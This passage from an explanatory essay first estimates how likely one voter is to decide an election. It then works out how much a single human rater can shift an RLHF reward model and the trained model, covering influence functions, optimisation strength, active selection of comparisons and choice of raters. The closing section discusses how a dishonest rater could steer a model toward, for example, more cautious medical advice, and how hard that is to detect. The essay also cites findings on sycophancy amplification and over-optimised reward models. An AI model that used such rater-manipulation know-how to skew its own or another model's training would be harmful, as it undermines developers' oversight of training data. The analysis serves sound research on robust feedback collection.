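| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Wyoming | under 1% | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 30 billion |

Pennsylvania's electors were about four times as likely to be critical as New Hampshire's, but a tied vote was one-tenth as likely in Pennsylvania, so voters in the two states had similar chances of deciding the election. California's electors were critical in most simulations, yet almost none of those simulations had a close vote in California.

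The number of electors per resident in a state is a poor guide to how likely its voters are to decide an election. Wyoming has many more electors per resident than California, but in Kremp's estimates a Wyoming voter was about four times less likely than a Californian to decide the presidency, and 30,000 times less likely than a voter in New Hampshire.

The larger probabilities in this table are more reliable than the smaller ones. Gelman considers the figures around 1 in a million pretty solid because a rough count of realistic outcomes gives similar answers. For example, about 700,000 people vote in New Hampshire, so a tie is one of about 42,000 possible results within 3 points either way, which is close to Kremp's estimate of 1 in 40,000. Gelman calls the figures around 1 in a billion speculative. They depend on how the model treats extremely unlikely outcomes, such as a tied vote in Wyoming,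 and there is hardly any data to check that against.

### A lower bound without a detailed forecast

Ord shows that even a very crude forecast gives a lower bound on the chance of casting a decisive vote. His argument covers elections with two candidates and a single count, and requires only the number of other voters and the underdog's chance of winning, $p_u$. Its one substantive assumption is that the forecast for candidate A's share of the vote has a single peak.

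Wherever that peak is, at least one side of the 50% line does not contain it. On that side, the curve can only rise or stay level as it approaches 50%. The side also holds all the outcomes in which one particular candidate wins, so its total probability is at least $p_u$, spread over about $N/2$ possible vote totals. Since the curve never falls on the way to the centre, a tie is at least as likely as the average outcome on that side:

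$$P(\text{pivotal}) \geq \frac{p_u}{N/2} = \frac{2p_u}{N}$$

In an even race, the chance that one ballot decides the election is at least $1/N$. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, it is at least $1/(5N)$, and with a 1% chance of winning, it is at least $1/(50N)$.

The true chance can be much higher than this floor. In the 52% example, the underdog wins about 25% of the time, so the floor with 100 million other voters is about 1 in 200 million, while the full forecast gives 1 in 9.4 million. The floor is so low because it allows for a strange worst case in which the underdog is as likely to win with 95% of the vote as with 51%. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), Zach Barnett also assumes that an underdog who wins is more likely to win by less than 10 points than by more. At least half of the underdog's chance of winning then comes from results between 50% and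 55% of the vote, which raises the floor fivefold, to 1 in 40 million in this example.

The single-peak assumption could fail if a forecaster expected a landslide but had no idea in which direction. The curve would then have a peak on each side and could be close to zero in the middle. Ord thinks this is very implausible as a forecast of a real election, and I see no reason to disagree for national races with regular polling.

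Elections with two levels are a bigger problem for the bound. Where constituencies have equal weight, one can apply the bound to the voter's constituency and to the contest between constituencies, then multiply the results. But Ord warns that many voters live in safe seats, where the local underdog has almost no chance. Even if the average chance of being pivotal is respectable, a few voters may have a good chance and many practically none.

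For a contested election with a single count, the floor rules out the astronomically small probabilities from Brennan's version of the coin-flip model. It also falls only in inverse proportion to the number of voters, $N$. If the underdog has a 25% chance, the floor is $0.5/N$. The highest figure that Edlin and his co-authors find plausible is $50/N$ when converted to a choice between A and B. Both limits fall a hundredfold when an electorate grows from 1 million to 100 million. The election results that Gelman, Katz and Bafumi analysed suggest a smaller drop, about 63-fold, because larger elections tend to be a little closer. Mulligan and Hunter, in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, also found that one-vote margins become rarer as elections grow, except among the smallest ones.

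### All or nothing

If the election in the 52% example could run 9.4 million times, one voter's choice between A and B would decide the winner about once. On average, that choice changes A's chance of winning by about one ten-millionth, but in any single election it either decides the winner or has no effect on who wins.

In a mass election, the number of pivotal voters is either zero or enormous, although voters' shares always add up to one. If A wins by 50,000,001 votes to 50,000,000, each of A's 50,000,001 supporters could have reversed the result by voting for B.

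Large stakes can offset these low odds. Edlin and his co-authors imagine an election in which a third of the population votes, the margin could be anything up to 6 points either way, and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen. In a country of 3 million people, each voter would then have about a 1 in 120,000 chance of securing a total benefit of $30 million, for an expected value of $250.

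## How far one rater can move a reward model and the model trained on it

A developer could measure how far one rater moves a reward model by training it twice, once with the rater's old answers and once with new ones. Doing this for every rater would take a lot of compute. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate without retraining how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly.

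### The influence-function approximation

Take a very simple reward model, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of features such as its length and its directness. The weights are the parameters, $\theta$. If a rater reverses their choice on some set $C$ of comparisons, the fitted parameters change by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx H^{-1}\sum_{n \in C} d_n, \qquad H = \sum_{n} p_n(1-p_n)\, d_n d_n^{\top}$$

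Here $d_n$ equals the features of the response the rater now prefers minus the features of the one they preferred before. A rater who switches from a long answer to a short one contributes a negative difference in length. Differences in the same direction add up, while opposite ones cancel.

The curvature matrix $H$, summed over the whole dataset, measures how steeply the total fitting penalty rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If thousands of comparisons provide evidence about length, the penalty rises steeply in that direction, and a few reversed choices barely change the weight on length. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ in effect divides the influence of those choices by the amount of evidence already in the dataset. $H$ also reflects which features occur together, so if direct answers are usually short, a reversed choice about directness can change the weight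 on length too.

The last quantity, $p_n$, is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers a given response to the other. The product $p_n(1-p_n)$ is 0.25 when raters are evenly split and 0.09 when they favour one response 90% of the time. Reversing one choice therefore moves the score gap almost three times as far in the 90% case as in the even split, though the gap in the 90% case must also move much further to change sign.

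With a single feature, the matrix is a number. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 comparisons, each between a direct answer (style A) and a cautious one (style B), and raters choose A 60% of the time. The fitted score gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ in A's favour, and the curvature is $20{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 4{,}800$. One rater labels 500 of the comparisons (2.5%). This rater used to choose A in 300 of them, the same 60% rate as everyone else, but now always chooses B. The 300 reversed choices change the gap by about $-300/4{,}800 = -0.06$.

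Refitting the model exactly gives nearly the same answer. When the rater has a 2.5% share, the overall rate for A falls from 60% to 58.5%, and the gap falls to 0.34. With a 10% share, the rate falls to 54% and the gap to 0.160. The approximation is slightly less accurate for this larger change, giving a gap of 0.155. An equal split gave each InstructGPT contractor a 2.5% share, and WebGPT's top five averaged 10% each.

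### When one rater reverses the preference

Neither rater changes which style scores higher in that example, but the one with the larger share does in a closer contest. Suppose raters choose A 52% of the time, so the gap starts at 0.08. If a rater with a 2.5% share switches to always choosing B, A's rate falls to 50.7% and the gap to 0.03. If a rater with a 10% share does the same, A's rate falls to 46.8% and the gap to −0.13, so B scores higher even though everyone else still chooses A 52% of the time.

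Suppose each rater chooses A over B at rate $p$, and one rater switches to always choosing B. The majority preference changes from A to B if that rater's share of the labels exceeds $1 - 1/(2p)$. This threshold is 3.8% when $p$ is 52% and 16.7% when $p$ is 60%.

A rater needs to be consistent to have this much effect. A rater with a 10% share who tossed a coin for every comparison would lower A's rate from 52% to about 51.8%, a shift of 0.2 points instead of 5.2. The coin tosses would also reverse many choices, but about as many towards A as towards B, so the feature differences would mostly cancel.

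### From a change in scores to a change in behaviour

The users of the final model never see these scores. How much the rater's switch matters to them depends on how hard the developer trains the language model to raise its score. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of a response with score $r$ by $e^{\beta r}$, and $\beta$ is larger when the developer optimises harder. (Many papers, such as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), use $\beta$ for the strength of the drift penalty instead, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.)

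If the starting model uses the two styles equally often, the trained model uses style A this often:

| Others choose A | Share of the rater who always chooses B | Score gap | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no such rater | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 0.34 | 58.5% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 0.16 | 54% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | no such rater | 0.08 | 52% | 69% | over 99.9% |
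| 52% | 2.5% | 0.03 | 50.7% | 57% | 94% |
| 52% | 10% | −0.13 | 46.8% | 22% | under 0.1% |

When $\beta$ is 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split, and the rater with a 10% share changes its behaviour by about 5 or 6 points in both the 60% and the 52% contest. When $\beta$ is 100, the same rater makes no visible difference at 60% but reverses the model's behaviour almost completely at 52%. Very hard optimisation makes the reward model work like a majority election, in which the size of the lead stops mattering and a small shift that reverses the lead changes nearly all of the trained model's behaviour.

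*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that are either 0 or 1. As the penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs it. Developers can also choose a method that preserves the split among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models, so that the fraction favouring a response matches the fraction of raters who favour it. If a developer trained a separate language model on each reward model and picked one at random for every request, a rater with a 10% share would have at most roughly a 10% say, however hard the developer optimised.

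Some developers skip this training and use best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. If every response in style A outscores every response in style B by any margin, and the model writes both equally often, best-of-16 returns a B response only when all 16 are in style B, which happens about once in 65,000 requests.

### What limits the change in behaviour

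The rater's effect depends on how often the starting model uses each style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how raters' bias towards agreeable answers spreads through training, and its results apply to any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't. In its formula, the change in how often the model shows the behaviour is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model shows it. Moderate optimisation will therefore have little effect on how often a model does something it almost never did at the start. In the 52% contest with $\beta = 10$, the rater with a 10% share raises the final rate of style B from about 0.5% to 3.5% if the starting model uses B 1% of the time, and from 31% to 78% if it uses both styles equally often.

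The table also gives each style a single score, but responses in the same style can score differently. Shapira and colleagues show that when optimisation is weak, the change in behaviour depends on the gap between the styles' average scores. When it is strong, rare responses with extremely high scores can matter more than the averages and can reverse the direction of the change. A rater could then shift the gap between the averages without changing the model's behaviour much, or have a large effect through a handful of unusual comparisons.

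Developers can limit the damage from a wrong sign by keeping the drift penalty strong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies training with an automatic checker that makes mistakes. Without the penalty, the model ends up entirely right or entirely wrong, depending on whether the checker is better or worse than chance. With it, the model settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that changes smoothly as the checker gets worse. The paper does not study human raters, but the table has the same pattern. The penalty still needs careful tuning. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and the penalty only counteracts it.

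*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters for millions of users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training went too far in version 12. One of Meta's reward models preferred that version's responses in over 70% of comparisons, but people used it less, and its use of emojis rose sharply. The team later recommended keeping that win rate below 65%.

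Some changes in a model's behaviour don't come from the reward model's scores. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, and the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. So a developer who notices more emojis can't assume that a rater liked them.

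### The chance of deciding which style wins

Because the sign matters so much under hard optimisation, we can ask how likely one rater is to decide it, as we would for one voter in an election. Suppose a forecaster expects the other raters to choose A 52% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A rater decides the sign if always choosing A would put A ahead and always choosing B would put B ahead.

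A rater who supplies 2.5% of the labels can decide whether A or B gets the majority if the other raters choose A between 48.7% and 51.3% of the time, which has a probability of about 27%. With 10% of the labels, the range widens to 44.4–55.6% and the probability rises to 88%. Under the same forecast of how the others choose, a voter among 100 million others has about a 1 in 9 million chance of deciding the election.

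The rater with a 2.5% share is about 2.5 million times as likely to be decisive as the voter. Part of this comes from making 500 comparisons instead of casting one ballot, and the rest from the total being 20,000 comparisons instead of 100 million ballots. Reversing just one comparison would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of changing the sign. A rater with a 10% share makes four times as many comparisons but is only about three times as likely to be decisive, because the range now covers most of what the forecaster considers plausible.

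The forecast of 52% describes a close contest, and its 3-point spread comes from elections, so neither number need apply to raters. If the forecaster expects 60% instead, the chance drops to about 1 in 570 for the 2.5% rater, about 7% for the 10% rater, and about 1 in 2 billion for the voter. If the forecaster knows little about a behaviour and expects a rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the two raters' chances are 7% and 29%.

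These calculations make two large simplifications. They cover only one behaviour, although comparisons about other behaviours can also shift the gap between A and B. They also assume that all raters judge the same mix of items, but a rater who labels 10% of a dataset might judge none of the comparisons between direct and cautious answers, or all of them.

### When only one person judges a type of prompt

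Developers often collect just one label per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. To imitate typical RLHF data, Kaufmann and colleagues randomly kept one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair. If one person also judges all the prompts of some type, the training data contains nobody else's preferences on those prompts.

Suppose 40 of the 20,000 comparisons (0.2%) are about mixing medicines, and one rater judged all 40, choosing the cautious answer in 30 of them. If the reward model treats medicine questions as a separate category, that rater's choices alone determine its scores there, and the fitted gap is $\ln(10/30) = -1.1$ in favour of caution.

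If the rater had chosen caution all 40 times, no finite gap between the scores would fit best, because a larger gap would always make those choices more probable. The influence-function approximation fails in this case. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large parameters, and the size of the gap depends on when they stop or how strong the penalty is.

Generalisation from other prompts may correct the lone rater. Suppose the reward model doesn't distinguish questions about medicine from questions about diet, and other raters judged 160 diet questions and chose the direct answer 60% of the time. The combined rate for direct answers is then 53%, and the gap is 0.12 in their favour. With these numbers, the other raters outweigh the lone one once they have judged more than 100 similar prompts. But the correction would be a mistake if people should be more cautious about medicines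 than about diet, and the reward model cannot infer whether they should from the labels alone.

Meta's results suggest that reward models don't generalise much from earlier conversations to later ones, at least when raters judge a subjective quality like how engaging a reply is. Nie and colleagues collected comparisons in batches and tested each reward model on batches it had not yet trained on. When raters had judged finished conversations, the models predicted their choices about 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When raters had chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy was 50% to 55%. Once the models had trained on a new batch, accuracy on that batch rose to at least 72% for finished conversations and at least 63% for live chats.

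The same team tested whether single labels make a worse reward model. Three raters judged each pair. One reward model trained on a randomly chosen label for every pair, and another only on pairs where all three raters agreed. On a test set of unanimous pairs, they scored 70.96% and 70.86%, up from 66.84% before training. The single-label model also trained on the disputed pairs, and this extra data may have made up for the noisier labels. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. The experiment shows that scattered disagreements average out over a whole dataset, but it doesn't test a lone rater who always leans the same way on one topic.

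A developer who keeps a record of who gave each label can also weight raters by how reliable they seem. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each MultiPref rater during training and weights their labels accordingly, so a rater's influence no longer depends only on their share of the labels. This raised one model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of response quality, from 36.7 to 41.1. MultiPref has four labels per pair, which makes unreliable raters easier to spot. If only one person rated a topic, the developer would have to estimate that person's reliability from their work on other topics.

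### Finding influential comparisons in real data

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to human feedback in a reward model of realistic size. They based the model on Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They adjusted only about 42 million parameters, but the full curvature matrix would still have had about 42 million rows and columns, so they used an approximation that never builds it.

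They first reversed some labels on purpose to test whether their method could find them. To simulate raters who prefer long answers, they reversed 6.6% of the labels in favour of the longer response. They then estimated how much each training comparison hurt the model's predictions on a separate set of 2,629 comparisons, in which the preferred response was helpful and short. Given one reversed and one untouched comparison, the method ranked the reversed one as more harmful 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels reversed in favour of flattering answers, the figure was 71%.

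Min and colleagues then ran the method on Anthropic's original labels. They took the 100 comparisons with the most harmful estimated influence, shuffled the responses, and asked four people, two of whom had worked on the paper, to choose the more helpful response without seeing the original label. The four judged 47 of the 100 labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. When the researchers looked for flattery instead of length, the numbers were 55 and 33.

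The method picked out the comparisons most likely to be wrong, so the 47% is not an error rate for Anthropic's data. Even the random samples are hard to interpret. Both came from the same collection of helpfulness data, but the judges rejected 13 labels in one and 33 in the other, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two training sets may have differed, or the judges may have applied different standards.

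Which comparisons count as harmful also depends on the test set. When the researchers tested on comparisons in which the preferred response was long, the method ranked reversed labels as more harmful than unaltered ones only 20% of the time. An influence score measures how a label affects agreement with a set of judgments, and someone has to choose whose judgments to use.

Min and colleagues scored individual comparisons rather than raters. A developer who knows which rater made each comparison could add up the scores for one person's comparisons, although the total would be less reliable than the exact calculation for a single feature. The standard derivation of such scores assumes a penalty with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have. The worst-case error of the approximation Min and colleagues used also grows with the size of the model.

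### Rankings with close scores

Developers and users also combine comparisons to rank language models. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models, fits one Bradley-Terry score to each model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to search for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking, then refitted the scores to confirm each result. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first.

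In both of those votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower, and upsets like these affect the fitted scores most. The search looked for the worst case, and two votes picked at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. On MT-bench, a smaller test with carefully written questions, changing the top model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were easier to change when the models' scores were close, just as a single vote matters more in a close election.

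Two groups of raters can disagree often and still rank models identically. MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts produced the same ranking of six language models, although they differed on 23.6% of the comparisons that Jha analysed when ties count as a verdict. Jha found the same pattern on MT-bench, where the people who wrote the test and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons but ranked six models identically.

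Jha argues that it took a good deal of luck for experts and crowdworkers to rank the MultiPref models in the same order. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples.

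A longer ranking would be more fragile because more models would share the same range of win rates. With ten evenly spaced models, Jha puts the chance that at least one changes position at 86%, and with twenty at over 99.9%. Jha extrapolates these figures from six models and assumes that the change of raters affects each model independently. Jha regards the figures as minimums because models on real leaderboards tend to cluster more tightly.

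A reward model ranks far more than twenty responses, and many of them will have nearly equal scores, so changing one rater's answers is almost certain to reverse some pairs. Most of those reversals will hardly matter, because the responses are about equally good or the developer optimises gently enough that a small gap has a small effect. The rater has much more influence when the near-tie is between two styles that the trained model uses across thousands of conversations.

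## How the choice of comparisons changes one rater's influence

The simplest way to choose which pairs of responses the raters see is to pick them at random. Under active selection, software picks the pairs whose answers should improve the reward model most, so the developer can collect fewer answers. Each answer then has more effect on the reward model, but whether each rater also has more effect depends on how the developer divides the work.

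### One round of active selection

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that repeats a short cycle:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For every possible pair of responses to a prompt, 100 variants of the reward model each estimate the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other.
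3. For each prompt, the software sends out the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most.
4. The software uses the 64 answers to update the reward model, its variants and the language model.
5. The cycle starts again with the next 64 prompts.

The variants start from different random numbers but learn from the same answers, so their estimates tend to be similar where those answers provide enough evidence. One test prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The estimates varied least for the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two would give the reward model almost no new information.

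The variants can agree about a pair even when people disagree about it. If all 100 variants put the probability at 0.5, the software moves on to another pair, even though raters may be evenly split. If half the variants put it at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the average is also 0.5, but a rater's answer would help show which half is closer to the truth.

### Which comparisons teach most

Other methods calculate the value of a comparison directly. With a single feature, such as length, the information that one comparison provides about the feature's weight is

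$$I = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first response and $d$ is the difference between the two responses on that feature. This is also the amount that the comparison adds to the curvature $H$, which earlier determined how far a reversed choice moves the scores. For the same difference in features, an even contest teaches almost three times as much as a 90–10 one (0.25 against 0.09) and about 25 times as much as a 99–1 one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds its method on this intuition and looks for near-ties.

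But a near-tie between two almost identical responses gives almost no information, because $d$ is close to zero. With one feature, a larger difference also pushes $p$ away from 0.5. If the feature's weight is 1, a difference of 0.5 gives 0.06 units of information, a difference of 2.4 gives 0.44, and a difference of 5 gives 0.17. At a difference of 2.4, raters choose the favourite about 92% of the time. With many features, two very different responses can still be nearly tied, for example because one is more accurate and the other is clearer, and such pairs are especially informative.

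A reward model with many features also needs a way to compare information about one feature with information about another. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies a standard rule from statistics called D-optimal design, which picks comparisons that make the determinant of $H$ as large as possible. This keeps the overall uncertainty about the parameters small. When the software adds one comparison at a time, the rule amounts to choosing the pair with the highest value of

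$$p(1-p)\; d^{\top} H^{-1} d$$

The second part, $d^{\top} H^{-1} d$, is approximately how far the score gap between these two responses would move if a rater reversed their choice. D-optimal design therefore favours pairs on which a single rater's choice has a large effect. Suppose a dataset already has 10,000 comparisons between long and short answers but only 100 between direct and cautious ones. If the comparisons are equally close and length and directness are unrelated, another comparison about directness scores 100 times as high on this criterion as another about length.

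### How many labels it saves

With fewer than 20,000 choices, Asghari and colleagues' system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but that extrapolates far beyond their data. The rater was simulated by a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Only part of the tenfold reduction comes from choosing better pairs, because the new system also updated its language model after every 64 choices, while ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons on responses from the starting model.

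*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used 30 language models to write candidate responses and another to judge the selected pairs. Its two new selection methods select pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. Models trained directly on 5,000 to 10,000 of these comparisons did better on four benchmarks than models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. The reduction was smaller for separate reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

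Melikidze and colleagues also tested a method that picks the pairs with the most uncertain outcome. It raised the average benchmark score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. They suggest that pairs with a large difference in quality give a clearer training signal than pairs of similarly strong answers. So active selection does not always give raters the closest pairs, and some of the best results come from fairly uneven ones.

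*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when training language models directly on comparisons in repeated rounds. It tested only one selection strategy, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The savings evidently depend a lot on the method and on what the developer compares it with.

### Influence per answer and influence per rater

When fewer answers are needed to reach the same precision, each answer has more influence, but each rater does not necessarily gain influence.

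In the earlier contest between direct answers (A) and cautious ones (B), raters choose A 60% of the time and the score gap is 0.41. Suppose only one in ten random pairs compares a direct answer with a cautious one. The other nine compare two answers in the same style, so they provide no information about this gap. A developer who collects 20,000 random pairs gets 2,000 useful ones. With active selection, the developer could collect only 2,000 useful pairs and learn the gap equally well.

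| Selection | Pairs collected | Raters | Average shift from reversing one answer | Shift if one rater switches to always choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20,000 | 40, equal shares | 0.0002 | −0.06 |
| Active | 2,000 | 40, equal shares | 0.002 | −0.06 |
| Active | 20,000 | 40, equal shares | 0.0002 | −0.06 |
| Active | 2,000 | 40, one with 10% | 0.002 | −0.25 for that rater |
| Active | 2,000 | 4, equal shares | 0.002 | −0.61 |

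Each answer is ten times as influential in the second row as in the first, but each rater gives 50 answers instead of 500, so a rater's total influence stays the same. In the third row, the developer keeps the original budget and spends it all on useful pairs. This estimates the gap more precisely without giving an answer or a rater more influence.

In the last two rows, a rater gains influence because their share of the useful pairs rises. A developer who needs a tenth of the answers may well hire a tenth of the people, especially if training good raters is expensive. With four raters, one person who switches to always choosing B changes the gap from 0.41 to −0.20, and cautious answers win.

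Even when raters judge the same number of pairs, some can supply more of the information on a particular question. Suppose 40 raters judge 50 pairs each, but only 400 of the 2,000 pairs contrast two styles, and those 400 arrive in a single batch handled by eight raters. Each of the eight supplies 2.5% of the dataset but 12.5% of the evidence about style. Active selection makes this more likely if it works through one uncertain topic at a time and few raters are working on the day a topic comes up.

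The same distinction holds when the model has many features. The D-optimal values of all the comparisons in a fitted Bradley-Terry model add up to the number of parameters, however many comparisons there are. Cutting the number of comparisons by 90% raises their average value tenfold, but the total shared among the raters stays the same.

### How an early answer changes later questions

In the table, the questions are fixed. In active selection, each answer also affects which questions come next, so an early answer can influence the final model both directly and through the later questions.

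Suppose the first rater to compare direct and cautious answers about medicines always prefers the cautious one. Once the reward model's predicted probability of that choice reaches 0.9, the information in another such pair falls from 0.25 to 0.09 (for the same $d$), and the software may select pairs on other topics instead. The first rater's choices could then remain the only evidence about medicines. If those choices had been mixed, the probability would have stayed near 0.5, and the software would probably have sent similar pairs to other raters.

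Changes in the language model can also remove a comparison. In a system like Asghari and colleagues', raters can compare a direct answer with a cautious one only if the model still writes both. Suppose raters' early choices reduce direct answers from 50% of what the model writes to 5%. A set of 16 responses then has a 56% chance of including at least one direct answer. If direct answers fall to 1%, that chance is 15%.

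Random selection would preserve the contrast less well. If the software drew two responses at random, they would differ in style 9.5% of the time when direct answers make up 5% of the output, and 2% of the time when direct answers make up 1%. Active selection can search the whole set for the rare contrast, but only if the reward model's variants still disagree about it, so it may either find the pair that corrects an early mistake or leave the mistake uncorrected.

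Sequential questioning also makes influence harder to define. Changing an early rater's answers changes the questions other raters receive, so their reports cannot be held fixed. The closest equivalent is to hold fixed how each person would answer any question they might receive. Influence functions do not measure a rater's effect through later questions, because they treat the questions as fixed.

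### Anthropic's weekly retraining

A developer can create this kind of sequential influence without any formula for choosing pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic project in which raters wrote their own prompts in open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the rater chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so a rater's first choice affected that rater's next three or so comparisons.

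Raters wrote prompts, so they influenced the topics as well as the answers. A rater who cared about mixing medicines could raise the subject repeatedly and might be the only one to raise it, although Anthropic generally discouraged repetition.

Early raters also affected what their colleagues saw. Anthropic collected its helpfulness data in three stages:

- For the first 44,000 comparisons, raters talked to a model that had not yet learned from their feedback.
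- For the next 52,000, a reward model trained on the first stage filtered the responses, usually by picking the best of 16 before a rater saw anything.
- For the last 22,000, raters talked to models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week for about five weeks.

Each week, the company added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new models on the combined data, so a rater's choices in the first week could shape the responses that everyone judged in the second. Choices in the last week could affect the final model only through the labels.

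The later stages were meant to collect comparisons between better responses, which are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the first stage's data, 70% on the second's and 67% on the third's. Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one entirely from the first stage and one drawn equally from all three. Raters clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

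The same researchers worried that RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, which would limit what later raters could compare. They partly addressed this by offering raters several versions of the model at once. Nobody measured how much any one rater's early choices affected later data, which would have required repeating the five weeks with those choices changed.

### Choosing which rater to ask

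Software can choose the rater as well as the pair. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small simulated problem. A program had to learn which of three conferences published the most relevant papers for a student. At each step it could recommend a conference or ask one of three professors to compare two types of paper. One professor answered at random, one was slightly better than random, and one was almost always right.

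Across 20 versions of the problem, a program that chose which professor to ask estimated the papers' relevance more accurately than one that was assigned a professor at random. The most accurate professor was not always the best one to ask. A nearly perfect rater's answers show only which of two options is better, but a rater who makes more mistakes when the options are close also provides some information about how far apart they are.

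To see why, give each rater a consistency $c$, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. The information from one comparison becomes $c^2 p(1-p)d^2$, and $p$ now depends on $c$ as well. With $d$ fixed at 1, compare an ordinary rater ($c = 1$) with a very consistent one ($c = 3$):

| Score gap | Ordinary rater | Consistent rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

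For the close pair, the consistent rater provides almost seven times as much information as the ordinary rater. For the lopsided pair, the ordinary rater provides about 40 times as much as the consistent rater, because the consistent rater would pick the worse response only once in about 8,000 comparisons.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimal design to choose the pair and the rater together. If most of the useful pairs are close, such a rule will keep choosing the most consistent rater unless the developer caps each person's workload. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes many older algorithms that also concentrate work, by first picking the most useful question and then sending it to the person with the best estimated performance on it. Choosing raters can therefore increase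 one person's influence far more than choosing pairs does.

Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they report it, but people disagree about what makes a good answer. If a developer estimates reliability from agreement with other raters, the software will send more work to people with majority views. To represent several views, a developer would have to treat these disagreements as differences in values, which Freedman and colleagues' model does not do.

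### Errors that stop cancelling

Active selection can increase a rater's effect without changing their share, because it changes which of their errors enter the data. Suppose a rater chooses direct answers 10 percentage points too often on medical questions and 10 points too rarely on legal ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. If the software scores medical questions as more informative and makes them 80% of the sample, the rater chooses direct answers 6 points too often overall.

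Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show this effect mathematically for AI judges. To counter it, they estimate the judge's bias along with the human preferences and choose pairs that help separate the two. They tested this method with 17 AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena. Their estimate of the harm to the final model's behaviour was 29.1% lower than with a similar method that ignored bias when choosing pairs. The method also needs some trusted human labels, because a judge's bias can't be detected without them. The mathematics would apply equally to a person with a stable bias, but the experiments did not include one.

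### Would active selection help a dishonest rater?

Close comparisons make a dishonest rater somewhat harder to detect. Neither answer looks odd when the reward model gives each a probability of 0.5, but if it gives one answer 0.9, choosing the other stands out and a developer might check it. Methods that favour lopsided pairs, such as those of Melikidze and colleagues, therefore make a dishonest rater easier to detect.

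A rater who does not know which questions are coming will find it harder to plan how to influence the model. Someone who wants the model to give more cautious medical advice might receive no medical questions, unless raters write their own prompts, as at Anthropic. The software can also send a doubtful pair of responses to a second or third rater. A developer who needs only 2,000 pairs instead of 20,000 could buy three ratings of each and still pay for 70% fewer ratings.

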